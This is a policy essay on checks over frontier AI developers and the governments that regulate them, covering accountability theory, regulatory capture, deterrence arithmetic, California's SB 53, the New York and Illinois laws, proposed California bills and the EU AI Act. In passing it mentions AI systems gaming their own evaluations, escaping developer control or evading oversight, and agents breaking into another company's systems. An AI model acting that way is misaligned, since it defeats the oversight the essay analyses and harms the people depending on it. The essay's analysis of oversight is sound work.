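# Checks and balances on AI developers and on the governments that oversee them

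## What checks and balances mean when the power in question is AI

Checks and balances on artificial intelligence (AI) are the powers of public bodies to see, question, delay, punish or reverse what AI companies do, and the powers of courts, legislatures and other governments over those public bodies. The companies concerned are frontier developers, the few that train frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, counted five to ten such firms in the United States and put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

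Outsiders, AI companies and governments can all misuse AI systems. Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* discusses Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Indonesia and Malaysia banned after users produced sexualized deepfakes of women and children. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes a hypothetical developer that, to hold its users' attention, gives a powerful in-house model full access to their behavior, emotional responses and social connections. In a case involving a government, the US Department of Defense classified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Some commentators saw this as political retaliation. Accidents, in which an AI system does harm that nobody intended, are separate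 from misuse, though the same authorities often deal with both.

AI developers set limits on themselves, which they can later remove. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rulebook for serious risks, used to commit the company not to train or deploy models until adequate safety measures were in place. In February 2026 the company largely dropped that commitment, and its chief scientist said unilateral commitments no longer made sense if competitors were racing ahead. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, ask who is in charge of those in charge. They want an expert federal agency to set rules of conduct for the industry, but someone would then have to oversee the agency.

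### Power against power

Constitutional writers faced this regress long ago. The French jurist Montesquieu observed that people who hold power tend to abuse it and to push it as far as it will go. His remedy, in Book XI of *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748), was that "power should be a check to power." He wanted different people or bodies to make the laws, carry them out and judge disputes under them, since a ruler who does all three can write an oppressive law, enforce it oppressively and then acquit himself. He also distinguished the power to ordain something from the power to annul what someone else has ordained. This distinction is useful for AI policy because many checks are powers to annul. A court can strike down an agency's order on AI, for example, without gaining the power to set AI policy itself.

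Forty years later, *The Federalist 51* addressed how to keep such a division from existing only on paper. James Madison and Alexander Hamilton both claimed the essay, but internal evidence points to Madison. His answer was to give the people in each branch the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." The members of one branch should therefore have as little say as possible over the appointment and pay of the members of another. Madison added a second division, between the federal government and the states, and called the result a "double security." He also wrote that the difficulty lies in first enabling a government to control the governed and then obliging it to control itself, an order that fits AI closely.

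Madison's argument does not fit AI perfectly. A constitution protects the powers of his officials, but an AI regulator's powers usually come from an ordinary statute, and the next legislature can take them away. He also assumes that the watcher gains something by resisting, but an official who hopes to work for the company they supervise has the opposite motive. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) carries the constitutional idea further than most. It proposes checks among four actors (the people, the state, enterprises and certain AI systems), on the ground that some systems already make consequential decisions with little human involvement. One can accept its case for dividing power without treating AI systems as one of the actors. The paper also concedes that its scheme presupposes a liberal-democratic state.

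### Answering to a forum

Dividing power does not by itself settle what each holder of power owes the others. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) defined accountability narrowly enough to test, as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens wrote about European public bodies, but under his definition the actor could also be a company.

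Transparency does not meet this standard. A developer that publishes a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits serious risks has informed the public, but nobody in particular is entitled to question it. The consequences need not come from the forum. Ombudsmen and audit offices, for example, often cannot punish the mismanagement they expose and depend on a parliament to put pressure on the minister. For Bovens, being held to account differs from merely providing information because a sanction is possible, even if nobody ever imposes one.

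Accountability in this sense applies to conduct that has already occurred. Some checks on AI come earlier, such as examining a model before the public can use it. Because these are powers to stop something, they belong to Montesquieu's scheme more than to Bovens's. Both writers also saw that checks can be excessive. Bovens warns of accountability "excesses," a dysfunctional accumulation of overlapping mechanisms, and Montesquieu thought that the Roman tribunes did great harm because they could halt the executive as well as legislation.

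### Why AI developers are hard to watch

A forum can only question what it knows about. Regulators and independent researchers can buy a car or a medical device, take it apart and test it against public science. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that they cannot do the same with the most advanced AI models, because companies build them under trade secrecy and confidentiality agreements and no university has the means to reproduce them. Governments therefore know largely what companies have chosen to disclose about these systems. The companies do not fully understand their own products either, because automated training produces the software and nobody has a scientific account of how or why it works.

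The gap is widest for models that a company uses only in-house, because internal use doesn't prompt the user complaints, outside research, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors that follow a public release. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site with live access to monitoring data, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing. They call the problem circular because oversight needs information that only oversight could compel companies to provide. Laws that cover internal use may still require limited disclosure. California's SB 53, for example, calls for confidential summaries of risk but not for the evaluation data behind them.

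Disclosure may also become less useful as AI systems improve. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) compared six existing arrangements for governing AI and found that disclosure works well against ordinary company secrecy, but poorly when the AI system games its own evaluation or has become part of the governing process. Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis, and six cases are not enough to separate the effects of more capable AI from those of immature institutions.

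AI can also change faster than the laws written to check it. A California bill of 2024, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a rough proxy for the next generation of models. The governor vetoed it that September, the same month OpenAI released o1, a model that improved by spending more computation on each answer as well as on training. OpenAI also released a much smaller version, o1-mini, that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that o1-mini would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill. Within months a newer small model, o3-mini, had matched the full-size o1 in both fields. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that laws should apply to large developers, identified by something like annual research spending, rather than to models with particular technical properties. This approach would cover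 the right firms, but it would not tell a regulator what those firms had built since the last report.

A regulator in this position needs help, and the people best able to provide it are employed by the companies. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Bribery is the crude form of such influence. In information capture, companies influence which problems reach the agenda, which facts officials receive and how much officials must read to find them. In cultural capture, officials come to share the industry's assumptions through common backgrounds, friendships or regard for its prestige. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources as the conditions that favor capture,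 and frontier AI meets all of them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that capture can happen without corruption, because regulators find it hard not to defer to the expertise of the firms they regulate. It treats this danger as a reason to avoid a central government regulator, whereas Wheeler and Baer, who also start from the power of a few firms, see that power as a reason to create one.

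It is harder to say how much capture has occurred. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with policy experts in early 2024. Most of the experts did not think that companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about the level of industry influence. The majority feared rules that were too weak, whereas the older economic theory of capture predicted strict rules that keep new competitors out. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a more pessimistic account. It identifies 249 instances of 27 patterns of capture in 100 news articles about four political events between 2023 and 2025. These patterns include officials owning shares in companies they regulated and former policymakers going to work for AI firms. But an instance of a pattern does not prove that a policy changed, and one would expect to find lobbying in articles about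 political fights over AI.

The best quantitative evidence covers only one narrow channel, public comments to regulators. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,664 comments to US federal agencies on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information. At equal length, comments from businesses contained less evidence than those from other groups, while universities, governments and civil society organizations cited more research and more law. The paper found little support for the view that comments alone are a means of information capture, in which businesses swamp regulators with technical material. It counted what commenters cited, so it doesn't show what officials believed or what companies told them in private. Companies also supply knowledge that regulators could not get elsewhere, so a rule excluding them would leave regulators less informed.

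### Deterrence and redundancy

Simple arithmetic shows why all this matters for the design of a check. The economic theory of deterrence goes back to Jeremy Bentham in 1789, and Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* revived it in 1968. In its plainest form, a company that cares only about money will obey a rule if

*p × F > g*,

where *p* is the probability that the authorities catch and punish a violation, *F* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from the violation. Take some illustrative numbers. A developer can save $20 million by skipping a safety test that the law requires, and the fine is $100 million. If the chance of punishment is 10 percent, the expected fine is $10 million and skipping the test pays. At 30 percent the expected fine is $30 million and it does not.

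A legislature could also leave the probability at 10 percent and triple the fine. Becker saw that this is the cheaper course, since a large number in a statute costs less than a staff of inspectors. It has limits, however. At a 1 percent chance of punishment the fine in the example would have to exceed $2 billion, and a company cannot pay more than it has. Mistakes weaken the threat further, as Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, explain. If investigators wrongly clear a share *a* of the violators they examine and wrongly punish a share *c* of the innocent, the condition becomes

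*p × (1 − a − c) × F > g*,

because some violators go free and some who obey pay anyway. With both error rates at 20 percent, the expected difference that obedience makes falls from $30 million to $18 million, and the developer skips the test after all. A regulator that has to rely on the company's own account of a technical matter is likely to make the first kind of error often.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same reasoning to India's data protection law, also with illustrative figures. Compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, while a company that defects risks a fine of 2.5 billion and a reputational loss of 1 billion. Compliance is therefore cheaper when the joint probability of a breach and a sanction exceeds about 2.9 percent. The paper infers that the regulator's capacity to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. But the threshold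 is low because the company gains little by defecting. If it stood to gain ten times as much, as it might by releasing a product ahead of a rival, the threshold would be about 29 percent.

Polinsky and Shavell offer one way around the limit on what companies can pay, which is to punish a dangerous act whether or not it causes harm. A fine for storing chemicals in a substandard tank can deter as well as a larger fine for a spill. A government ministry, however, pays its fines with public money, so its officials more often fear having a decision reversed, losing a vote or losing their post.

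The second model concerns the number of watchers. Suppose, again for illustration, that a regulator, an outside auditor and a legislative committee each catch half of all abuses, and that one catch is enough to stop an abuse. If their failures are independent, the share that escapes all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 percent. Now suppose that all three rely on the same company disclosure, which omits half of all abuses. All three miss the omitted half, so 50 percent of abuses escape, the same share as with one watcher.

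Engineers call this common-cause failure. Paté‐Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) criticize some program managers' belief that a backup component halves the risk of failure, which is true only if the components fail independently, and they rarely do. *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA paper, states that no amount of redundancy can bring the chance of failure below that of the common cause. In the example, if the disclosure omits 30 percent of abuses and each watcher still catches half of the total, about 32 percent escape all three watchers. A fourth watcher reduces that to about 30.5 percent, and even a hundredth cannot bring it below 30. A new source of information, such as an employee who talks or an inspector with direct access to the model, would do more than any number of extra watchers reading the same disclosure. Montesquieu noticed a similar problem in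 Venice, where separate councils legislated, governed and judged but made up "almost one and the same power" because all their members came from the same nobility.

Two qualifications apply. First, if three watchers can each veto a project, and each independently blocks 10 percent of harmless projects by mistake, together they block about 27 percent. Second, many checks work in sequence, with one body detecting an abuse, another bringing the case and a third deciding it. If each does its part half the time, only 12.5 percent of abuses meet with any consequence.

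### Five questions for any check

Checks differ so much in legal form that it helps to ask the same questions of each. Who watches whom? The answer should name an actor and a forum, because "society" has no legal power to demand evidence. What can the watcher see, and does that include anything the company or ministry under scrutiny did not select? What can it compel, such as a document, a delay, a payment or a withdrawal from the market? Who can overrule it? A court, a legislature or a president may have that power, which protects against a bad regulator but can also leave a good one powerless.

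The last question is what happened when someone tested the check. A lack of fines can mislead, because it could mean either that every company obeys the law or that nobody detects the violations. Finding out which is true requires facts that became public in some other way, such as through a break-in, a lawsuit or a leak.

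## California's disclosure law and the state laws modelled on it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, was the first American state law written for frontier developers. It works mainly by disclosure. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report serious incidents to the state. New York and Illinois have since borrowed much of the law, and in December 2026 California lawmakers introduced bills that would go much further.

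### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, first proposed a stricter bill, SB 1047. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes it in its analysis of SB 53. SB 1047 would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity safeguards and a way to shut it down completely. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An outside auditor would have checked compliance, the Attorney General could have requested unredacted records, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the law's scope. If a model caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent risk to public safety, the developer would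 have faced a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30 percent for a repeat offense.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, after what San Francisco Public Press describes as intense pressure from 165 industry opponents. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it did not account for whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He remained open to state regulation, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted," especially if Congress did nothing. He also commissioned a working group to propose something better grounded in evidence. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie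 Endowment for International Peace, a think tank.

The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) that June. The report dealt with transparency, incident reporting, independent evaluation and which developers a law should cover. In July, Senator Scott Wiener rewrote SB 53 based on its advice, according to his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*.

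Amendments then narrowed the bill in the first week of September, just before the final votes. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. Developers would no longer have to publish risk assessments of models used only in-house, and would instead give the state confidential summaries.

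It is unclear who obtained these changes. Wiener told San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, his office would not name the organizations involved, and the Senate Rules Committee released letters from interest groups but no direct communications with him. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic, which later supported the bill. Opponents' letters had attacked the early whistleblower provisions, which the amendments then cut back. That sequence is consistent with industry influence, but Wiener would also have had his own reasons to give way if he feared a second veto. Governor Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, and his office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presented it as a way to protect the public while the industry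 kept innovating.

### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the act's duties apply to large frontier developers.

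The computing test depends on how much computing a developer used to train a model, which companies often don't disclose. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026 were OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI was known to be a large one. Others may have passed the threshold without announcing it. Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and leaves out small models however capable they are. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

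The law concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore excludes a cyberattack that a person directs step by step, even if it causes that much damage.

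A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it handles ten matters. These include the capability levels it considers dangerous, the safeguards it applies at each level, its protection of unreleased models against theft, its use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used in-house will get around the company's oversight. The company chooses the content but must then comply with it, which gives the law most of its force by turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty. But the company can change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A developer that wanted to abandon a commitment, as Anthropic did with its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, could do so lawfully. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) makes this its main objection and argues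 that a federal law should let agencies set minimum safety measures.

A developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model no later than the day of release. A smaller frontier developer has to state only basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and the languages it supports. A large one must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though it may lawfully report that none did. Because the report may appear on the same day as the model, the state may have no time to study it beforehand, and the act gives the state no power to delay a release.

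Large developers send the California Office of Emergency Services summaries of their risk assessments for models used in-house, either every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law defines "critical safety incident" so narrowly that it is unclear whether it required a report on the Hugging Face break-in of 2026, in which AI agents compromised another company's systems.

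SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what they removed and keep the full version for five years. SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General request the full version, but SB 53 has no equivalent clause.

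Under California's act, the federal government's "lawful activity" cannot count as a source of catastrophic risk. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body, which limits the state's check on companies that work for the federal government.

### What a million-dollar penalty can deter

Only the Attorney General can sue under these provisions, and a court can award at most $1 million per violation. In the deterrence model, the expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of punishment, so it cannot exceed $1 million for a single violation. A company that cares only about money will therefore commit any violation that gains it more than that, even if it is certain to be caught.

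The developer in the earlier example saves $20 million by skipping a safety test. With a 10 percent chance of a $1 million penalty, its expected penalty is $100,000 per violation, so a court would have to count 200 separate violations before the total matched the savings. The act does not specify how to count violations. For a company whose annual revenue just reaches the $500 million threshold, $1 million is about 17.5 hours of revenue.

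The $10 million cap in the earlier draft would have reduced the 200 violations to 20. Under SB 1047, the developer of a model that cost $1 billion to train could have faced a first penalty of up to $100 million, but only after the model had caused harm or come close to doing so. SB 53 punishes the omission itself, as Polinsky and Shavell recommend where a company could never pay for the full damage, and this design is sound, but the legislature set the fine very low.

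Whether a $1 million fine deters a violation depends on the duty. Publishing a framework costs little, so the fine may well exceed what a company would save by not publishing one. Keeping to the framework can cost far more. If a company has promised to hold back a dangerous model until its safeguards work, and each month of delay costs it $50 million in sales, the fine will not change its decision. Bad publicity or the fear of a lawsuit from injured customers might, but those pressures existed before SB 53. The penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under the act.

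The first official evidence on compliance is due in 2027. From January 1 of that year, the Office of Emergency Services must report annually on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower reports received. Both will give anonymized totals, and the public cannot obtain the underlying reports through a records request. Legislators may learn, for example, that companies reported four incidents, but not which companies reported them.

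### The case for trusting first

*Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), gives the fullest account of why SB 53 is so light. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a legislature that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. It lets developers design their own risk management, because they hold most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose what they do. Government bodies are then supposed to verify these disclosures. The working group's 2025 report first set out this approach.

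SB 53 does much more to promote trust in AI companies than to verify their claims. Officials receive the companies' own summaries, but the law gives them no inspector or auditor to check those summaries against the facts. The Institute for Law & AI adds that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behavior, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in when something is dangerous but legal.

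Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step and name three gaps. California needs more capacity to evaluate models independently. It must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It must also prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI takes over AI research entirely and each system helps build a more capable successor. Much else depends on how officials carry out the law, including how detailed they expect frameworks to be and which incident reports they examine first.

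The careers of the people involved show how few experts there are. Cuéllar, who helped lead the working group and write the Carnegie report, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen, another of its writers, went to the Office of Emergency Services, which badly needs people who can read a technical risk assessment. Although the moves to the companies do not discredit the report's arguments, they fit a pattern that worries scholars of regulatory capture, in which the same small group advises the state and staffs the industry.

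### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stronger law than California's. The Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, required companies to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 only after lawmakers had agreed to amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the act imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity." San Francisco Public Press reports that OpenAI had lobbied her to bring the act into line with California's SB 53, as had Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

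New York's amended RAISE Act now requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's law and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows. Unlike California's law, it has a regulator. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the act and can write rules under it, so New York can adapt some requirements without waiting for its legislature. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls some of the act's other provisions a marked departure from California's.

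Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. It was the first state law to require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). That duty and the duty to publish a framework take effect a year after the rest of the act (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

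| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | September 29, 2025 | December 2025; amended March 27, 2026 | July 6, 2026 |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | Required |
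| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Separate maximum for repeat violations |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

New York's penalty for repeat violations is three times the figure in the deterrence model but still far below the gain in the $20 million example. The state's shorter reporting deadline may matter more, because an authority that hears of an attack after three days can still warn other likely victims.

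Lawyers disagree about whether the three acts amount to one standard. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine sees a de facto national standard, because a developer is unlikely to build a separate model for each state. The second view is stronger on disclosure, since one framework could largely satisfy all three laws. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market, which would make it expensive for a developer to avoid them. The laws differ on audits, which only Illinois requires, but an audit's findings about a company's practices would be just as relevant in California and New York.

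### Employees as a source of information

The whistleblower rules are important to SB 53 because employees can tell the state what a company's own summaries leave out. The rules forbid frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to deal with the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and inform directors and officers every quarter.

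Critics object that "covered employees" are only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. San Francisco Public Press notes that this excludes contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry, as well as board members and most ordinary staff. Aviation, rail and car safety laws protect contractors and let them report any safety hazard. The working group had also recommended protecting contractors and third parties. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* adds that lawsuits will be long and expensive because the law's remedies are unclear and don't include compensatory or punitive damages.

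Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version by telling San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified, some would use the protection unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Trade secrets are a weak reason to exclude contractors, because the protected reports go to officials and managers, not to the press. Wiener defended the narrower version by saying that the law, unlike California's general whistleblower statute, protects warnings about practices that are legal.

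Under SB 53, a covered employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that a danger exists, although an advocate quoted by San Francisco Public Press thinks employees who predict a catastrophe would have to prove their prediction. Other employees also have some protection before harm occurs, contrary to what San Francisco Public Press states. The Institute for Law & AI explains that California's older whistleblower statute protects every employee who reports a violation of law, and SB 53 added legal requirements that a company can violate. A junior engineer who learns that the company has hidden an incident or ignored its framework is therefore protected when reporting it. Employees outside the safety staff remain unprotected if they report a grave danger that breaks no rule, and contractors are unprotected whatever they report.

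The remedies for retaliation are uneven. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A court can order temporary relief, which stays in place during an appeal. The employee's own lawsuit is a more serious threat to the company than the state's fine for retaliation, which is at most $10,000. If state penalties were the only consideration, a company could expect to save money by silencing an employee whose report raised the chance of a $1 million penalty by more than one percentage point.

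### What an auditor would need to see

An independent audit is supposed to supply the verification that SB 53 lacks. An auditor who reads only the published documents still relies on the company's own account. To judge whether a developer follows its framework, an auditor would need the unredacted framework and the test results behind each published summary. The auditor would also need records of who decided to release a model and on what evidence, logs of incidents the company chose not to report, and access to models used only in-house. Interviews with staff would show whether they follow the written procedures.

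In the redundancy model's earlier example, three watchers who relied on the same incomplete disclosure missed about 32 percent of abuses, and adding a fourth barely helped. Adding an auditor inside the company who catches half of all abuses, disclosed or not, would lower the share missed to about 16 percent. This assumes that the company cannot steer the auditor away from what it wants to hide.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, addresses that assumption by proposing four AI Assurance Levels for how much confidence an audit can justify. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems with restricted access, close to the best outside testing that companies already allow. Levels 2 and 3 give auditors deeper access and rely less on the company's word. At Level 4, verification is continuous and should hold up even if the company tries to deceive its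 auditors, which would make it strong enough to support an international treaty. The paper recommends Level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Labelling audits this way would help the public, because a week of reading documents and months of examining models can both be called an independent audit.

Auditors also need oversight. Illinois makes developers hire their own, and an auditor that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. California has begun to address this problem without requiring audits. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) report in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that Newsom signed bills on independent audits in September 2026. Under SB 813, which the legislature passed in the same session, the state would set qualifications and standards for "independent verification organizations," according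 to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. An expert interviewed by CIO Dive said that safety audits work best against defined expectations. SB 53 lets each company set its own expectations, so an auditor could certify perfect compliance with a weak framework.

Confidentiality is another difficulty, because an auditor with deep access will learn trade secrets. AB 1405, a 2025 California bill, dealt with this by requiring registered AI auditors to maintain confidentiality, with exceptions. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, these include a subpoena, an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator, and review by a professional body that checks the quality of audits. Such exceptions allow a regulator to find out what the auditor saw and other auditors to check whether it did its work properly.

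### AB 1 and SB 27

On December 7, 2026, the first day of the new legislative session, California lawmakers introduced several bills on frontier AI. The state's Department of Justice and Attorney General Rob Bonta are formal co-sponsors of the two most prominent. Bonta is well placed to know the limits of SB 53 because he enforces it, and he is now asking the legislature for a stronger law.

AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, would rewrite SB 53. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it, and the Assembly's speaker, Robert Rivas, is a co-author. Its main proposal is to station independent evaluators inside the companies, according to PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026). These evaluators could watch a model during training and in-house use, months before the company publishes a transparency report. The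 bill would also extend the law to more companies and to the development of models, according to Washenko's *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (2026).

In *RTFB*, a commentary on the text of both bills, Mowshowitz (2026) gives the new threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 53's and the same as the European Union's. The bill would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk, and it has sections on emergency shutdown, new penalties and a California Frontier AI Preparedness Center. Mowshowitz supports it, expecting its sponsors to fix some technical flaws. Evaluators who spend years inside one company could come to share its outlook, which is the cultural capture that Wei and colleagues describe. Regularly rotating evaluators between companies would reduce that risk, but they would know each company's systems less well.

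SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, would regulate the pace of AI development. Large frontier developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, independent verifiers would check the reports, and the bill would cap the computing used to build more capable systems. State senator Josh Becker introduced the bill, which would let the Office of Emergency Services set limits. Mowshowitz writes that it would also require minimum spending on safety and security and a waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research, and that it could limit how fast or how far capabilities advance.

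A cap on the share of computing spent on research would not stop research from growing. If a company may devote half its computing to research and then doubles its data centers, its research computing can double too. An absolute limit would restrict research more, but officials would have to set it and keep revising it as the technology changed. Companies would also have an incentive to classify research as customer service, so enforcing the cap would depend on verifiers' access to internal records. One OpenAI employee whom Mowshowitz cites thinks AB 1 seems good but has doubts about proportional caps, while another supports both bills. Mowshowitz also endorses SB 27, though he writes that a year earlier he would have feared poor or overly aggressive implementation.

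That fear has some basis. SB 27 would give an emergency office that currently receives summaries and incident reports the power to slow an entire industry. A mistaken limit could hold back harmless or valuable work, and a company that disagreed would presumably go to court. Legislators will take up the bills when the session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027 (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). Congress could still preempt them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes a federal discussion draft that would, for three years, displace state laws on the development of AI models.

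## The EU AI Act and its layers of supervisors

The European Union's AI Act lets the AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive), examine a frontier model directly and take it off the market. California's SB 53 does not give a public authority either power. The Act became law on August 1, 2024, and takes effect in stages. The duties on developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or fine those developers until August 2, 2026 (Soares 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). By early December, the Commission had sent them formal requests for information, but no proceedings that could lead to a fine had become public.

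### Duties on developers

Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that places it on the European market. The rules apply wherever the provider has its headquarters, and providers outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024).

Article 53, in the European Commission's consolidated text, places four duties on the provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must document how it trained and tested the model and give this documentation to the AI Office on request. It must tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

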